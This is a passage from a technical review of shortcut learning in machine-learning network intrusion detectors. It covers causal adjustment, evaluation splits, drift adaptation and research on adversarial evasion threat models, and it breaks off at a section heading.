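The two-feature example fails the first condition because the attack causes both the rapid connections and the laboratory machine's TTL, so the arrows run from $Y$ to $B$ and from $Y$ to $S$. Nothing can block the direct path $B \leftarrow Y$. Forcing a harmless program to open connections quickly wouldn't make it malicious, so the causal effect of $B$ is zero and $P(Y=1\mid do(B=1))$ is 0.5. The 0.58 from the formula is still a valid average of the model's outputs, but it isn't the effect of behaviour on maliciousness. Janzing and colleagues explicitly limit their causal argument to how inputs affect a program's output, whatever causes what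 in the outside world.

Some researchers draw the causal arrow from sample to label instead. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, treat an image's pixels as the cause of its label, because annotators look at the pixels when choosing one. *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* (2025) also focuses on links from sample to label when it uses a causal diagram to check an intrusion dataset. This is reasonable if an analyst labels each flow by inspecting it, but many datasets derive labels from the attacker's address. The machine then causes both the behaviour and the label, so $S$ lies on a back-door path and adjustment is the right tool. However, the adjusted prediction is useless, because behaviour makes no difference to the recorded label once the address is known. The prediction is the same for a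 port scan as for a visit to a web page.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also create bias. In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, a study of image classifiers, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) show this for a diagram in which the image and a hidden cause both affect $S$, and the hidden cause also affects $Y$. Two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known. For example, if a path is wet, learning that it hasn't rained makes a sprinkler more likely. Holding $S$ fixed therefore creates a spurious association between the image's content and its label.

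Qin and colleagues also rewrite the formula as a weighting of training samples, in which each sample counts $1/P(B\mid S)$ times. In the two-feature example, these weights give 0.58 again, whereas weights of $1/P(S\mid Y)$ give 0.80. Qin and colleagues' weights break the link between the shortcut and the behaviour, but the laboratory accidentally linked the shortcut to the label. A developer who wants to remove that accidental link should therefore prefer weights of $1/P(S\mid Y)$.

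### Sampling the average, and what it costs

With one two-valued shortcut, the exact average needs two predictions per flow. Real fields have far more values. The source port and the TCP window size field each have 65,536 possible values and TTL has 256, which makes about 1.1 trillion combinations. A program can instead draw $K$ values at random and compute

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(b,s_k).$$

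The typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. In the example with equal weights, it is 0.41 for a single draw and 0.04 for 100 draws. With nine draws, the detector would miss about 25% of attacks with $B=1$ because their average happens to fall below 0.5. With 100 draws, it would miss about 3%. Using the same balanced set of values for every flow avoids these random misses in the example and gives identical flows identical scores.

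Averaging requires $K$ predictions per flow. A sensor that handles 10,000 flows a second would have to make a million predictions a second at $K=100$. Randomised smoothing, a certified defence against small input changes, takes a lot of compute for the same reason. A developer could reduce the compute by training a second model to reproduce the averages from $B$ alone, but it might then be simpler to delete $S$ and retrain.

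Randomising $S$ completely during training forces the model to learn from $B$, and the finished detector needs only one prediction per flow. Averaging cannot add to what a model has already learned, so if a detector learned only $S$, the overall average gives every flow the same score. Retraining it with random $S$ could produce the 80% accurate detector.

*NetSentry* (2022), an intrusion detector, uses the training approach. Its developers added copies of denial-of-service attacks with altered payload features, so that the model would learn to recognise those attacks without relying on these features. They kept the features because they might help identify other attacks, such as Slowloris. Averaging over them at prediction time would have hidden them from the model for every attack. The developers report that the augmentation improved several supervised models.

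Many methods that cite back-door adjustment also work during training. Sui and colleagues classify graphs, such as molecules. Nobody has listed the shortcut's values, and editing a molecule can make it chemically invalid, so their network learns to split each graph's internal representation into a causal part and a trivial part. During training, it combines the causal part of one graph with the trivial part of another, chosen at random, and keeps the first graph's label.

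They tested this on artificial graphs where 90% of one class contained the same irrelevant pattern. A standard graph network's accuracy on unbiased test graphs rose from 86.0% to 93.3%. But it also rose from 90.9% to 95.1% when the training data had no such bias, so removing the shortcut may explain only part of the gain. On eight real datasets, most improvements were small. On one set of molecules, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 89.2%, with a standard deviation of over seven points. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) also approximates the back-door sum by random sampling, but none of this work is evidence about network traffic.

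### Three ways the average can fail

A developer has to know which features are shortcuts to average them away, and choosing the wrong feature can be worse than doing nothing. In the example, averaging over $B$ given $S$ would produce a pure shortcut detector, with a score of 0.95 when $S$ is 1 and 0.05 when $S$ is 0. That detector would still be 95% accurate on the laboratory recording, so the benchmark wouldn't reveal the mistake. If a developer averages over TTL but overlooks a checksum that identifies the same machine, the model can still recognise the machine from the checksum.

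The choice of distribution is a second problem. An operator might reasonably take values of $S$ from the company's own traffic. If attacks are rare there and $S=1$ in 5% of flows, the overall average drops to 0.21 for $B=1$ and 0.05 for $B=0$. With the old threshold of 0.5, the detector would never raise an alarm. If $S=1$ in more than about 60% of flows, the detector would flag everything. Flows with $B=1$ always score 0.16 higher than the others, so a new threshold would solve the problem, but the operator would need labelled traffic to choose it well.

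Weights given $B$, by contrast, must come from the laboratory recording, even though the accident happened there, because they have to match the probabilities the model learned. If the operator used weights from a network where $S$ is 1 in half of all flows and unrelated to $B$, the 0.80 would fall back to 0.58.

The third problem is that a sampled value may not fit the rest of the flow. Giving a TCP flow the protocol number of UDP leaves it with connection flags that UDP doesn't have. Changing only the packet count makes the flow's statistics inconsistent, as averaging two rows does. The training data contains no such rows, so the model's scores for them may mean very little, but the average still includes those scores. Even possible combinations can be rare or absent in the training data. If nearly all the scans came from one machine, the model has hardly any basis for scoring a scan with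 another machine's TTL.

Weighting the values of $S$ by their probability given $B$ avoids impossible combinations in principle, because those combinations have zero probability. But estimating the distribution of $S$ for every combination of dozens of features is probably harder than training a detector without $S$. An easier improvement is to copy all the suspect features together from one real flow, which at least keeps TTL and window size consistent with each other.

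Another option is to correct each altered row. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, does this for a different purpose, to set the threshold of a detector that outputs a set of possible labels. Li's program adds random noise to features an attacker could control, then adjusts the row so that whole numbers stay whole and totals, means and rates agree. Li cautions that the result is consistent only as a table row and may not match any real sequence of packets. This may be good enough for averaging over a shortcut, since nobody has to send the packets, but the row still has to resemble traffic the model can judge.

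### What intrusion-detection researchers have tried

The closest candidate is a method for coping with wrong labels. In *CoLD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide a flow's features into causal ones, which determine the true label, and non-causal ones, which can influence a wrong label. Because the two groups are related, their diagram contains a back-door path from the non-causal features through the causal ones to the true label. They argue that wrong labels make a model rely on the non-causal features.

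Despite this diagram, CoLD does not compute a back-door sum or average predictions over the values of a shortcut. It works as follows:

1. Put correlated features next to each other and split them into overlapping subsets.
2. Replace randomly chosen features of each flow with those of another flow in the same training batch.
3. Train an encoder, without labels, so that the subsets of one flow have similar representations and each can reconstruct the whole flow.
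4. Assign a label to each subset's representation with a mixture of Gaussian distributions.
5. Discard the flow if any subset's label differs from the recorded one, and train the final classifier on the rest.

The second step resembles drawing $S$ from its overall distribution, but it applies to behavioural features as much as to shortcuts. CoLD also averages the representations of a flow's subsets, which are different views of the same unaltered flow.

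CoLD works well even when many training labels are wrong. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the training labels in MALTLS-22, a dataset of encrypted malicious traffic, CoLD's macro-F1 was 88.8%, against 86.1% for the best alternative and 4.4% for an ordinary intrusion detector. With 40% corrupted, training the final classifier without first discarding suspect flows reduced macro-F1 from 91.8% to about 86%. However, the test flows were a fifth of the same datasets, so a shortcut would have worked as well on them as on the training flows.

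The filter might even strengthen a shortcut. In the two-feature example, the 5% of malicious flows with $S=0$ are valuable because they show that attacks can come from other machines. If one subset of features depended mainly on $S$, it would probably label those flows benign, and CoLD would discard them as mislabelled. Yang and colleagues did not test for this.

Other causal work on intrusion detection is further from marginalisation. *Improving the Accuracy of Network Intrusion Detection with Causal Machine Learning* (Zeng, Peng and Zhao, 2021) uses causal intervention to find and delete noisy features, keeping only features with a causal link to attacks. *Causal-IDS* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls causal intrusion detection "a largely unexplored frontier". Its detector learns from benign traffic how each feature depends on others, then flags flows that break those relationships. On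 part of CIC-IDS2017, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for an autoencoder, a neural network that flags traffic it cannot reconstruct. At a false-positive rate of 5%, though, they caught about 29% and 28% of attacks respectively. The evaluation also included the benign flows used for training. Two of the detector's twelve features are initial TCP window sizes, which can identify a laboratory machine.

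## How can a test reveal whether the shortcuts are gone?

A test can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in the test data. In the earlier notation, $P_{\text{test}}(S\mid Y)$ must differ from $P_{\text{train}}(S\mid Y)$. If the two are equal, the detector that follows $S$ in the two-feature example will be 95% accurate, however many flows the researchers test it on. Each common way of dividing or altering traffic changes some shortcuts and leaves others intact.

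| Test | Shortcuts it can expose | Shortcuts it leaves in both training and test data |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of flows | Hardly any | Machines, timetable, tools, labelling errors |
| Separate captures | Details peculiar to one capture | Machines, tools, and the timetable if captures of one attack are close in time |
| Later traffic | Clock times, and addresses or software that have changed | Anything that stayed the same, often including the attacking machine |
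| Simulated change | The fields that the researchers altered | Every field they left alone |
| Another dataset | Most details of one laboratory | Tools and software that both laboratories used |

### Random splits and held-out campaigns

Near-duplicate flows can make a random split too easy. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) measured this effect on CIC-IDS2017. On a random split, the best models separated attacks from benign traffic with an F1 of 0.997. When Campos held out one whole attack campaign at a time, using recording days as a substitute where the dataset did not mark campaigns, the best F1 fell to 0.596.

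The same procedure gave 0.949 on a corrected release of the dataset, so faults in the original labels and flow records probably explain much of the drop. Campos kept only successful attacks in the corrected data, so the two results are not perfectly comparable. Some held-out campaigns used a tool missing from the training data, so a missed attack does not necessarily indicate a shortcut.

Testing on held-out campaigns cannot expose an artefact that all the campaigns share. On the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, one model recognised a surprisingly large share of cross-site scripting attacks, which inject malicious code into web pages. The evidence of such an attack is in the content of a request, which flow records omit. Campos suspects the model learned a side effect of how the dataset's creators staged the attack.

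Some researchers hold out much smaller units. In *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, Moczkodan and Ragab (2026) kept all flows with the same addresses, ports and protocol on the same side of the train-test split. This hardly affected most models, and a random forest's macro-F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.778. The result is weak evidence that the models don't rely on shortcuts, because a flood or scan can open thousands of similar connections, which would still end up on both sides.

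One model in that study, a Transformer that reads sequences of 20 flows, did fall sharply, from 0.775 to 0.549. But Moczkodan and Ragab had also changed how they filled sequences that were too short. They had originally repeated the last flow, which gave the model a clue to the conversation's length, and now used zeros that the model ignored. With the new filling and the old random split, the Transformer scored 0.53, so the change in filling had caused the drop. Without this matched comparison, the researchers could easily have blamed the drop on memorised conversations.

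### The CyberFlowIoT-GICAP study

Roy and Minu kept whole capture files out of training to test models on CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, the device-network benchmark in which one machine sent nearly all the attacks. Of its 3.6 million flows, 849,395 come from a purely benign recording and the rest from 126 captures, most of which mix attacks with benign traffic. For each attack type, they used 80% of the captures for training and the others for testing. They trained four kinds of model on four feature sets, with three random seeds. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, with standard deviations.

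| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps (75) | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 89.86 ± 6.42 |
| Host identifiers also removed (69) | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 89.33 ± 6.45 |
| Behaviour only (55) | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |
| Behaviour plus timestamps (61) | 99.28 ± 0.42 | 97.37 ± 1.17 | 84.07 ± 13.03 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

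The bottom row shows that a shortcut survived the split. The dataset's creators ran each type of attack in its own period, so a held-out capture comes from the same period as the training captures of that attack. LightGBM, a gradient-boosting method, can isolate that period with two cuts in time and then apply behavioural rules within it. The linear model's suspicion score can only rise or fall steadily with time, and the model gained nothing from the shortcut.

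The clearest evidence comes from ARP spoofing, in which an attacker tricks devices into sending their traffic through the attacker's machine. LightGBM's recall for this attack rose from 35.66% to 99.50% when the model had timestamps, and both figures varied by less than half a percentage point between random seeds.

Most other differences in the table are less certain. With a standard deviation of 8.18 points and three seeds, the standard error of the mean is about 4.7 points, which is larger than LightGBM's 4.2-point gain from using behaviour alone. All four models improved, but they used the same splits, so their gains are not independent evidence. Differences calculated within each seed would be more informative, but Roy and Minu report only means and standard deviations. The neural network's apparent decline with timestamps may come from a single bad run. Its recall for denial-of-service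 attacks was 72.52% with a standard deviation of 47.57 points, which is consistent with two nearly perfect runs and one at about 18%.

Roy and Minu also trained LightGBM on a conventional random split of the flows.

| Features | Recall, separate captures | Recall, random split | Macro-F1, separate captures | Macro-F1, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps | 80.60% | 93.49% | 88.36% | 87.99% |
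| Host identifiers also removed | 79.65% | 93.65% | 88.07% | 88.00% |
| Behaviour only | 89.25% | 94.45% | 92.58% | 88.65% |
| Behaviour plus timestamps | 99.86% | 99.42% | 99.28% | 99.57% |

Roy and Minu attribute the rise in recall, of up to 14 points, to flows from the same capture appearing in both the training and test sets. For the behavioural features, a change in the mix of attacks explains the rise equally well. ARP spoofing makes up 8% of all attack flows, but its share of a test set depends on which captures the researchers hold out. Weighting LightGBM's recall for each attack on separate captures by that attack's share of all attack flows gives an overall recall of 94.4%, almost exactly the random-split result. The 14-point rise came from a different feature set and may have a similar cause, but Roy and Minu do not report recall by attack for those features.

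Random splitting was not uniformly flattering either. On behavioural features, precision fell from 86.78% to 73.44%, which lowered macro-F1 by almost four points.

DNS-beaconing recall fell from 27.78% to zero in three of the models, and this is the hardest result to interpret. The linear model never caught any of these flows. Roy and Minu conclude that the three had memorised the attacker's address. But the behavioural set also lacks ports and application fields, and they do not report recall with only the host identifiers removed. The result may also rest on very few flows, since the reported mean of 27.78% and standard deviation of 4.81 points match recalls of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/4.

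### Splitting by time

Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic resembles real use, but it works badly on recordings with a fixed timetable. When Moczkodan and Ragab tested on the last fifth of CIC-IDS2017, the test set contained only two of their 13 classes.

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) compares two kinds of time split on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Three models reached a macro-F1 of about 0.8 on a random split and did equally well when trained on the earliest 60% of each class and tested on the rest. When a single cutoff time separated all the training data from the test data, macro-F1 fell to about 0.02, because seven attack families appeared only after the cutoff.

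Neither time split is a good test for shortcuts. The class-by-class split can divide a single attack session in two, leaving the same machine and tool on both sides. The single cut mainly measures whether a detector recognises attacks it has never seen, and a detector might fail at that even if it uses no shortcuts. A better test would use a second session of the same attack, recorded later and from another machine.

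Traffic recorded on a working network does not follow a laboratory timetable. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) uses recordings from a link between Japan and the United States. A random forest trained and tested on traffic from 2021 had an AUC of 0.90, but one trained on traffic from 2011 scored 0.61 on the 2021 data. The AUC of a neural network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79. The labels come from a combination of automatic detectors, so some of the decline may reflect changes in what those detectors flagged.

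In *Evaluating Lightweight Transformers for Network Intrusion Detection under Temporal Drift*, Jardim Neto and Marcondes took yearly samples from the same network link between 2007 and 2024, trained on all the years up to a given point, and tested on later ones. Four models scored between 0.28 and 0.57 on a measure based on attack-class F1 in the year after training. All four had exceeded 0.98 on a random split, but that split came from a different dataset, so the gap does not directly measure how much the models degrade over time.

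The share of anomalous flows also varied from 2.1% in 2017 to 86.3% in 2023, which changes F1 even if the detector works equally well. With a constant recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, F1 would be about 0.39 in 2017 and 0.88 in 2023. Researchers who compare years should therefore report recall and the false-positive rate separately.

### Altered clocks and pooled datasets

Researchers can also alter a suspected shortcut and check whether performance changes. *Time-Robust Evaluation for Multi-Dataset Intrusion Detection Reveals Temporal Shortcuts and Strong Baselines* (McCleary, 2026) does this in TRACER, a benchmark that puts seven public datasets into a common format. The study's time controls reset the starting point of the timestamps, shifted times circularly and masked schedule information. They reduced the macro-F1 of several sequence models by 0.31 to 0.48 and changed which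 model ranked highest. Under these controls, the best compact sequence model, Mamba, scored 0.594, while XGBoost scored 0.761 in the pooled benchmark.

Pooling datasets can add a shortcut, because a model can learn which dataset a flow came from. For example, in the categories that CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019 share, attacks make up about 62% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 97% of CIC-DDoS2019. A detector trained on both could rate a flow as more likely to be an attack just because it resembles the flows in CIC-DDoS2019. This would raise the detector's score on a random split of the pooled data, but lower it on a test that holds out one dataset entirely.

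McCleary also checked whether the splits overlapped. Splits with no record identifiers in common could still overlap in content, and the sampled splits still shared broad groups of traffic.

Altering fields shows precisely whether shortcuts remain in those fields, but not whether they remain in others. ShortcutCatcher's imitation of a new network has the same limit.

### Testing on another dataset

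Testing on a second dataset changes many details at once, including some that nobody suspected. Models usually do poorly on such tests. *Cross-Dataset Temporal and Semantic Generalization of Intrusion Detection Models* reports macro-F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.96 within four datasets from 2017 to 2024, and drops of about 0.20 to 0.27 on later data. Kılıç and Şengül's much larger drop, to below 0.13, came from a harder task with eight classes.

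Campos found that performance across datasets depends on which one is used for training. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 separated attacks from benign traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with an F1 of 0.776, slightly better than the 0.767 that the best model trained within CSE-CIC-IDS2018 achieved on held-out campaigns. When trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on CIC-IDS2017, the random forest scored only 0.459. Testing on another dataset is therefore not always harder than testing on held-out campaigns, particularly when the two datasets contain similar attacks and the held-out campaigns use new tools.

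These two datasets come from the same institute, which used similar attack tools and the same program to compute flow statistics. Any artefact of that program may appear in both. A good transfer result would be more convincing if the second dataset came from a different laboratory and was processed with different software.

The choice of score can also hide a failure. When Campos trained XGBoost on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to name the type of attack, the model scored an F1 of 0.813 on CIC-IDS2017 but a balanced accuracy of 0.286. About 80% of the test flows were benign, so the high F1 mostly reflects benign traffic. The proportion of attacks matters too. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) found that balancing the classes could reverse which of two industrial networks seemed harder.

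A low score may reflect missing information rather than shortcuts. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a random forest trained on UNSW-NB15 was only 38% accurate on ToN-IoT. The two datasets shared just seven features, and according to the study, dropping the others may have removed useful evidence. Features can also be lost because datasets name them differently. In *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, the researcher found 24 shared features by matching column names exactly, and 45 after reconciling different names for the same quantity.

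### When a lower score is the truer one

If the score on the original recording drops after mitigation, the mitigation may have removed either a shortcut's contribution or real evidence. The two-feature example shows how a second network helps to distinguish between these.

| Features available in training | Accuracy in the laboratory | Accuracy where $S$ is unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|
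| $B$ and $S$ | 95% | 50% |
| $B$ only | 80% | 80% |
| $S$ only | 95% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

Deleting $S$ lowers accuracy in the laboratory and raises it elsewhere, which is good evidence that $S$ was a shortcut. Scores in the netUnicorn experiments likewise fell on the campus recording and rose on cloud traffic. $B$ is the only real evidence, but deleting it before $S$ changes neither score because the detector isn't using it. Once $S$ is gone, deleting $B$ lowers both scores from 80% to 50%. Developers should therefore retest apparently useless features each time they successfully remove a shortcut.

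When a mitigated detector does badly on a second network, training another detector on that network with the same features can help show why. If the local detector succeeds, the features contain enough information, and the problem is that the first detector's learning didn't transfer. If it also fails, the features may be inadequate. This check also needs separate captures for training and testing, because the local detector could learn shortcuts of its own.

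The behavioural features are probably inadequate for detecting DNS beaconing, because each lookup looks ordinary and only its repetition by one device is suspicious. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that evidence of an attack is often spread over several flows and hosts, and over minutes to days. Counting a device's regular lookups over an hour might restore the lost signal without reintroducing the attacker's address.

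Some researchers train on shuffled labels as a control. In *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, this gave a macro-F1 of 0.065, close to chance for 15 classes. The control is useful for catching programming errors, but it cannot show that a detector is free of shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks the link between a shortcut and the label. Training a model on the suspected shortcut alone is more informative. If that model does well on the test set, the test set cannot show whether a detector relies on the shortcut.

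### Detecting and adapting to shift after deployment

Networks keep changing after a detector passes its tests, and operators rarely have labels for new traffic. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, designed a system that adapts without manual labelling:

1. Train an autoencoder on labelled traffic so that normal flows have similar internal representations and attacks have different ones.
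2. Score each new flow by its similarity to the average normal flow, and give it a provisional label according to whether the score fits past normal traffic or past attacks better.
3. Convert the scores of old and new flows into probabilities of being normal, and use a permutation test to decide whether the two distributions differ.
4. If they do, select a small set of old and new flows that reproduces the new distribution.
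5. Retrain a copy of the model on this set, with a penalty for changing which flows the original model considered similar. The penalty should keep the copy from forgetting older traffic.

They trained the system on 2007 traffic from Kyoto University, adapted it to 2011 traffic and tested it on traffic from 2011 to 2014. In another experiment, they adapted it from CIC-IDS2017 to CIC-DDoS2019. Its F1 was up to 11.72% higher than with OWAD and up to 7.42% higher than with SSF, two earlier adaptation methods that use manual labels.

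The second experiment is weak evidence that the detector learned to recognise behaviour, because the inputs included encoded addresses, flow identifiers and timestamps. Normal traffic was also so rare in CIC-DDoS2019 that the researchers generated 98% of the normal flows by interpolation. A detector might recognise those synthetic flows by their inconsistent statistics.

Provisional labels pose a more general problem because they come from the model that needs correcting. Suppose the detector in the two-feature example moves to a network where $S$ is unrelated to the label. $B$ and $S$ agreed in 77% of the training flows but agree in only 50% of the new ones, so middling scores become more common. A comparison of score distributions could detect this shift. But the detector still follows $S$, so half of its provisional labels are wrong, and retraining on them would reinforce the shortcut.

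A few reliable labels help, though not always enough. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* describes a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that labelled almost everything benign on both recording days of CIC-DDoS2019. The researcher rescaled the model's scores using the true labels of up to the first 10% of each day's flows, then tested it on the rest. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, rose from −0.08 to 0.71 on one day, but only from −0.04 to 0.26 on the other.

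On the first of those days, the model already ranked attacks above benign flows fairly well and mainly needed a different threshold, but on the other it ranked them poorly. The predicted probabilities became much more accurate on both days, so an operator who monitored only their accuracy would have missed the difference in ranking.

Rescaling the scores cannot repair a detector that relies on a shortcut. In the two-feature example, a flow with only $S$ scores 0.83 and a flow with only $B$ scores 0.17. On the new network, the flow with $B$ is more likely to be an attack, but any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores still ranks it lower. The operator has to retrain the detector on correctly labelled traffic, preferably without $S$.

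### A test protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for comparing a detector before and after mitigation:

1. **Keep the history of every flow.** Record its capture, machine, campaign and time, but do not give these to the model unless the detector's purpose justifies it. Check for near-duplicates across each split, and compute any scaling from the training data alone.
2. **Use the same splits for both detectors.** Run many more than three, and publish the difference on each one. Change only the mitigation, so that a new split or data format cannot cause the result.
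3. **Make the splits progressively stricter.** Start with a random split for reference, then hold out captures, machines and later sessions of known attacks. Report attacks that are missing from the training data separately.
4. **Check what each split can expose.** Train a model on the suspected shortcuts alone. If it still scores well, use a stricter split.
5. **Alter the suspected fields in test flows.** Recalculate dependent values such as checksums, leave the detector unchanged, and count how many decisions change.
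6. **Test on another network.** Choose one with different equipment and attack tools, and use its data only after all design choices are final. Train a local detector on the same features to see how much information they contain.
7. **Fix the alarm threshold in advance.** Choose it for a false-positive rate that the operator can handle. Report recall and the number of test flows for each attack, and estimate precision at the attack rate expected in use.

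## What can an attacker change, and what makes a test adaptive?

An attacker looks for the change that a particular detector handles worst, and tests on other networks rarely find it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker may find it by searching.

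### The attacker's goal, knowledge and limits

Carlini and colleagues say every evaluation should begin with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, we can't tell which results would count as failures. Against an intrusion detector, the attacker's usual goal is evasion, in which the attack works and the detector labels its traffic benign.

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) list five things an attacker might have some power over. They assume the attacker already controls at least one machine in the network.

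| Power over | What the attacker gains | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Can train a similar detector | Unlikely, because the data sits on a protected machine or with a vendor |
| Feature set | Knows which properties of traffic matter | Partial knowledge is realistic, since an expert can guess common features |
| Trained model | Knows where the model divides benign from malicious | Unlikely |
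| Feedback | Learns whether given traffic raised an alarm | Limited at best |
| Manipulation | Can change packets, or the feature rows computed from them | Packets are realistic, but changing rows requires control of the detector's own software |

An attacker can't easily learn whether the detector flagged their traffic, because alarms go to the security team. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three exceptions. The detector may block traffic automatically, so the attacker sees which connections fail. The attacker may also break into the detector's console, which is unlikely, or buy the same commercial product and experiment on it in private. Probing the real detector also risks setting off other defences.

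A test of shortcut removal needs a sixth item, which is whether the attacker knows which fields the developer deleted, randomised or averaged over.

The attacker's options are also limited, because packets have to follow the protocol, the attack has to keep working, and the change must not take too much time or other resources. Slowing a scan of 1,000 ports from ten probes a second to one every five minutes, for example, stretches it from under two minutes to about three and a half days. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises an influential list of constraints from Pierazzi and colleagues: which transformations are available, whether they preserve what the attack does, whether they survive preprocessing, and whether the result is plausible. Pierazzi and colleagues also introduced the term "side-effect features" for features that change unintentionally when an attacker alters a real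 object to change another feature.

### Searching for the worst feasible change

These limits turn the adaptive test into a search. Let $t$ be the traffic of an attack, and let $\mathcal{A}(t)$ contain $t$ and all other traffic that would achieve the same goal within the attacker's limits. Let $\phi$ convert traffic into features, and let $f$ be the score from the finished detector, including any mitigation. The attacker wants to find

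$$\min_{t'\in\mathcal{A}(t)} f(\phi(t')).$$

An attack can evade the detector if its minimum score falls below the alarm threshold. Recall against an adaptive attacker is the share of attacks whose minimum score stays above the threshold. Researchers can rarely compute this minimum exactly, so they search for it. Finding a score below the threshold proves that the detector is vulnerable, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

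The result depends heavily on what $\mathcal{A}(t)$ contains. The table shows recall in the two-feature example when the attacker can set $S$ (the laboratory machine's mark), $B$ (rapid connections) or both to 0.

| Attacker can change | Detector that follows $S$ | Detector with $S$ deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 80% |
| Only $S$ | 0% | 80% |
| Only $B$ | 95% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

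Deletion protects against an attacker who can disguise the machine but has to scan quickly, and backfires if the attacker can scan slowly but cannot disguise the machine. A researcher who lets the attacker change only $S$ would report that deletion worked completely.

Some mitigations add randomness when the detector is in use. For those, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a standard technique that targets the expected score. If $r$ stands for the random choices, the search becomes

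$$\min_{t'\in\mathcal{A}(t)} \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[f_r(\phi(t'))\bigr],\qquad \mathbb{E}_r[f_r]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{r_i}.$$

A single draw can mislead the tester. In the two-feature example, half of all draws give a flow with $B=1$ a score of 0.17. This looks like an evasion, but a detector that averages many draws would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

If the detector instead makes one draw per flow and compares that score with the threshold, the attacker should minimise the probability of an alarm, which is one half here. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations optimised an objective that did not match the attacker's actual success, so even a perfect search could fail.

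### Feature rows that no traffic could produce

Most researchers run the search on feature rows, because editing a table is much easier than changing an attack. Atif and Ali, for instance, moved each attack flow partway towards the average benign flow. They call this an established approximation of realistic evasion, and their constraints rule out impossible values such as negative byte counts. They acknowledge that a real attacker might still be unable to produce the altered flows.

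At full strength, their method gives every attack flow the same values for the editable features, those of the average benign flow. A detector that labels such a row benign may not be making a mistake. Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) raise this objection more generally in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*. They applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic, and suggest that the detector's errors might arise because the attacks distort the traffic classes, not because the detector has real weaknesses. They present this as an initial warning, so it doesn't refute every feature-space result.

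In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues measured how often edited rows contain contradictory values. They took 4,788 denial-of-service flows from UNSW-NB15 that their neural network had detected, and edited timing features, volume features such as packet sizes, or both, by up to a tenth of each feature's range in the training data. One editing method, FGSM, uses the model's gradient to choose the direction in which to change each feature. The other, PGD, recalculates the direction after each of 30 small steps.

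Eight checks tested whether the fields of a flow contradicted each other. For example, the mean packet length must lie between the minimum and the maximum, and two fields that both record total bytes must agree. Every original row passed. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Features edited | Method | Flows that evaded | Evasions that broke a relationship | Evasions without a break, as a share of all flows |
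|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 2.0% | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 56.3% | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | 99.97% | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 98.5% | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

Only one of the 3,895 evasions produced by editing volume features with PGD passed the checks, although this attack looked like the most effective. Every contradiction in the timing-only attacks came from a row that had reply times for a flow with no replies.

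The last column does not measure the true danger either. It could be too low, since these attacks were not designed to keep the rows consistent and a search that was might find many more valid evasions, or too high, since a consistent row may still describe traffic that nobody could send. When Espindola and colleagues changed packets and extracted the features again, no row failed a check, but they did not measure how often those flows evaded the detector.

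Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, note that the usual attack methods ignore the rules for well-formed traffic, because those rules apply to packets and the methods edit summaries of the traffic. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, question whether training a detector on edited summaries protects it against changed packets.

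### One setting on the attacker's machine

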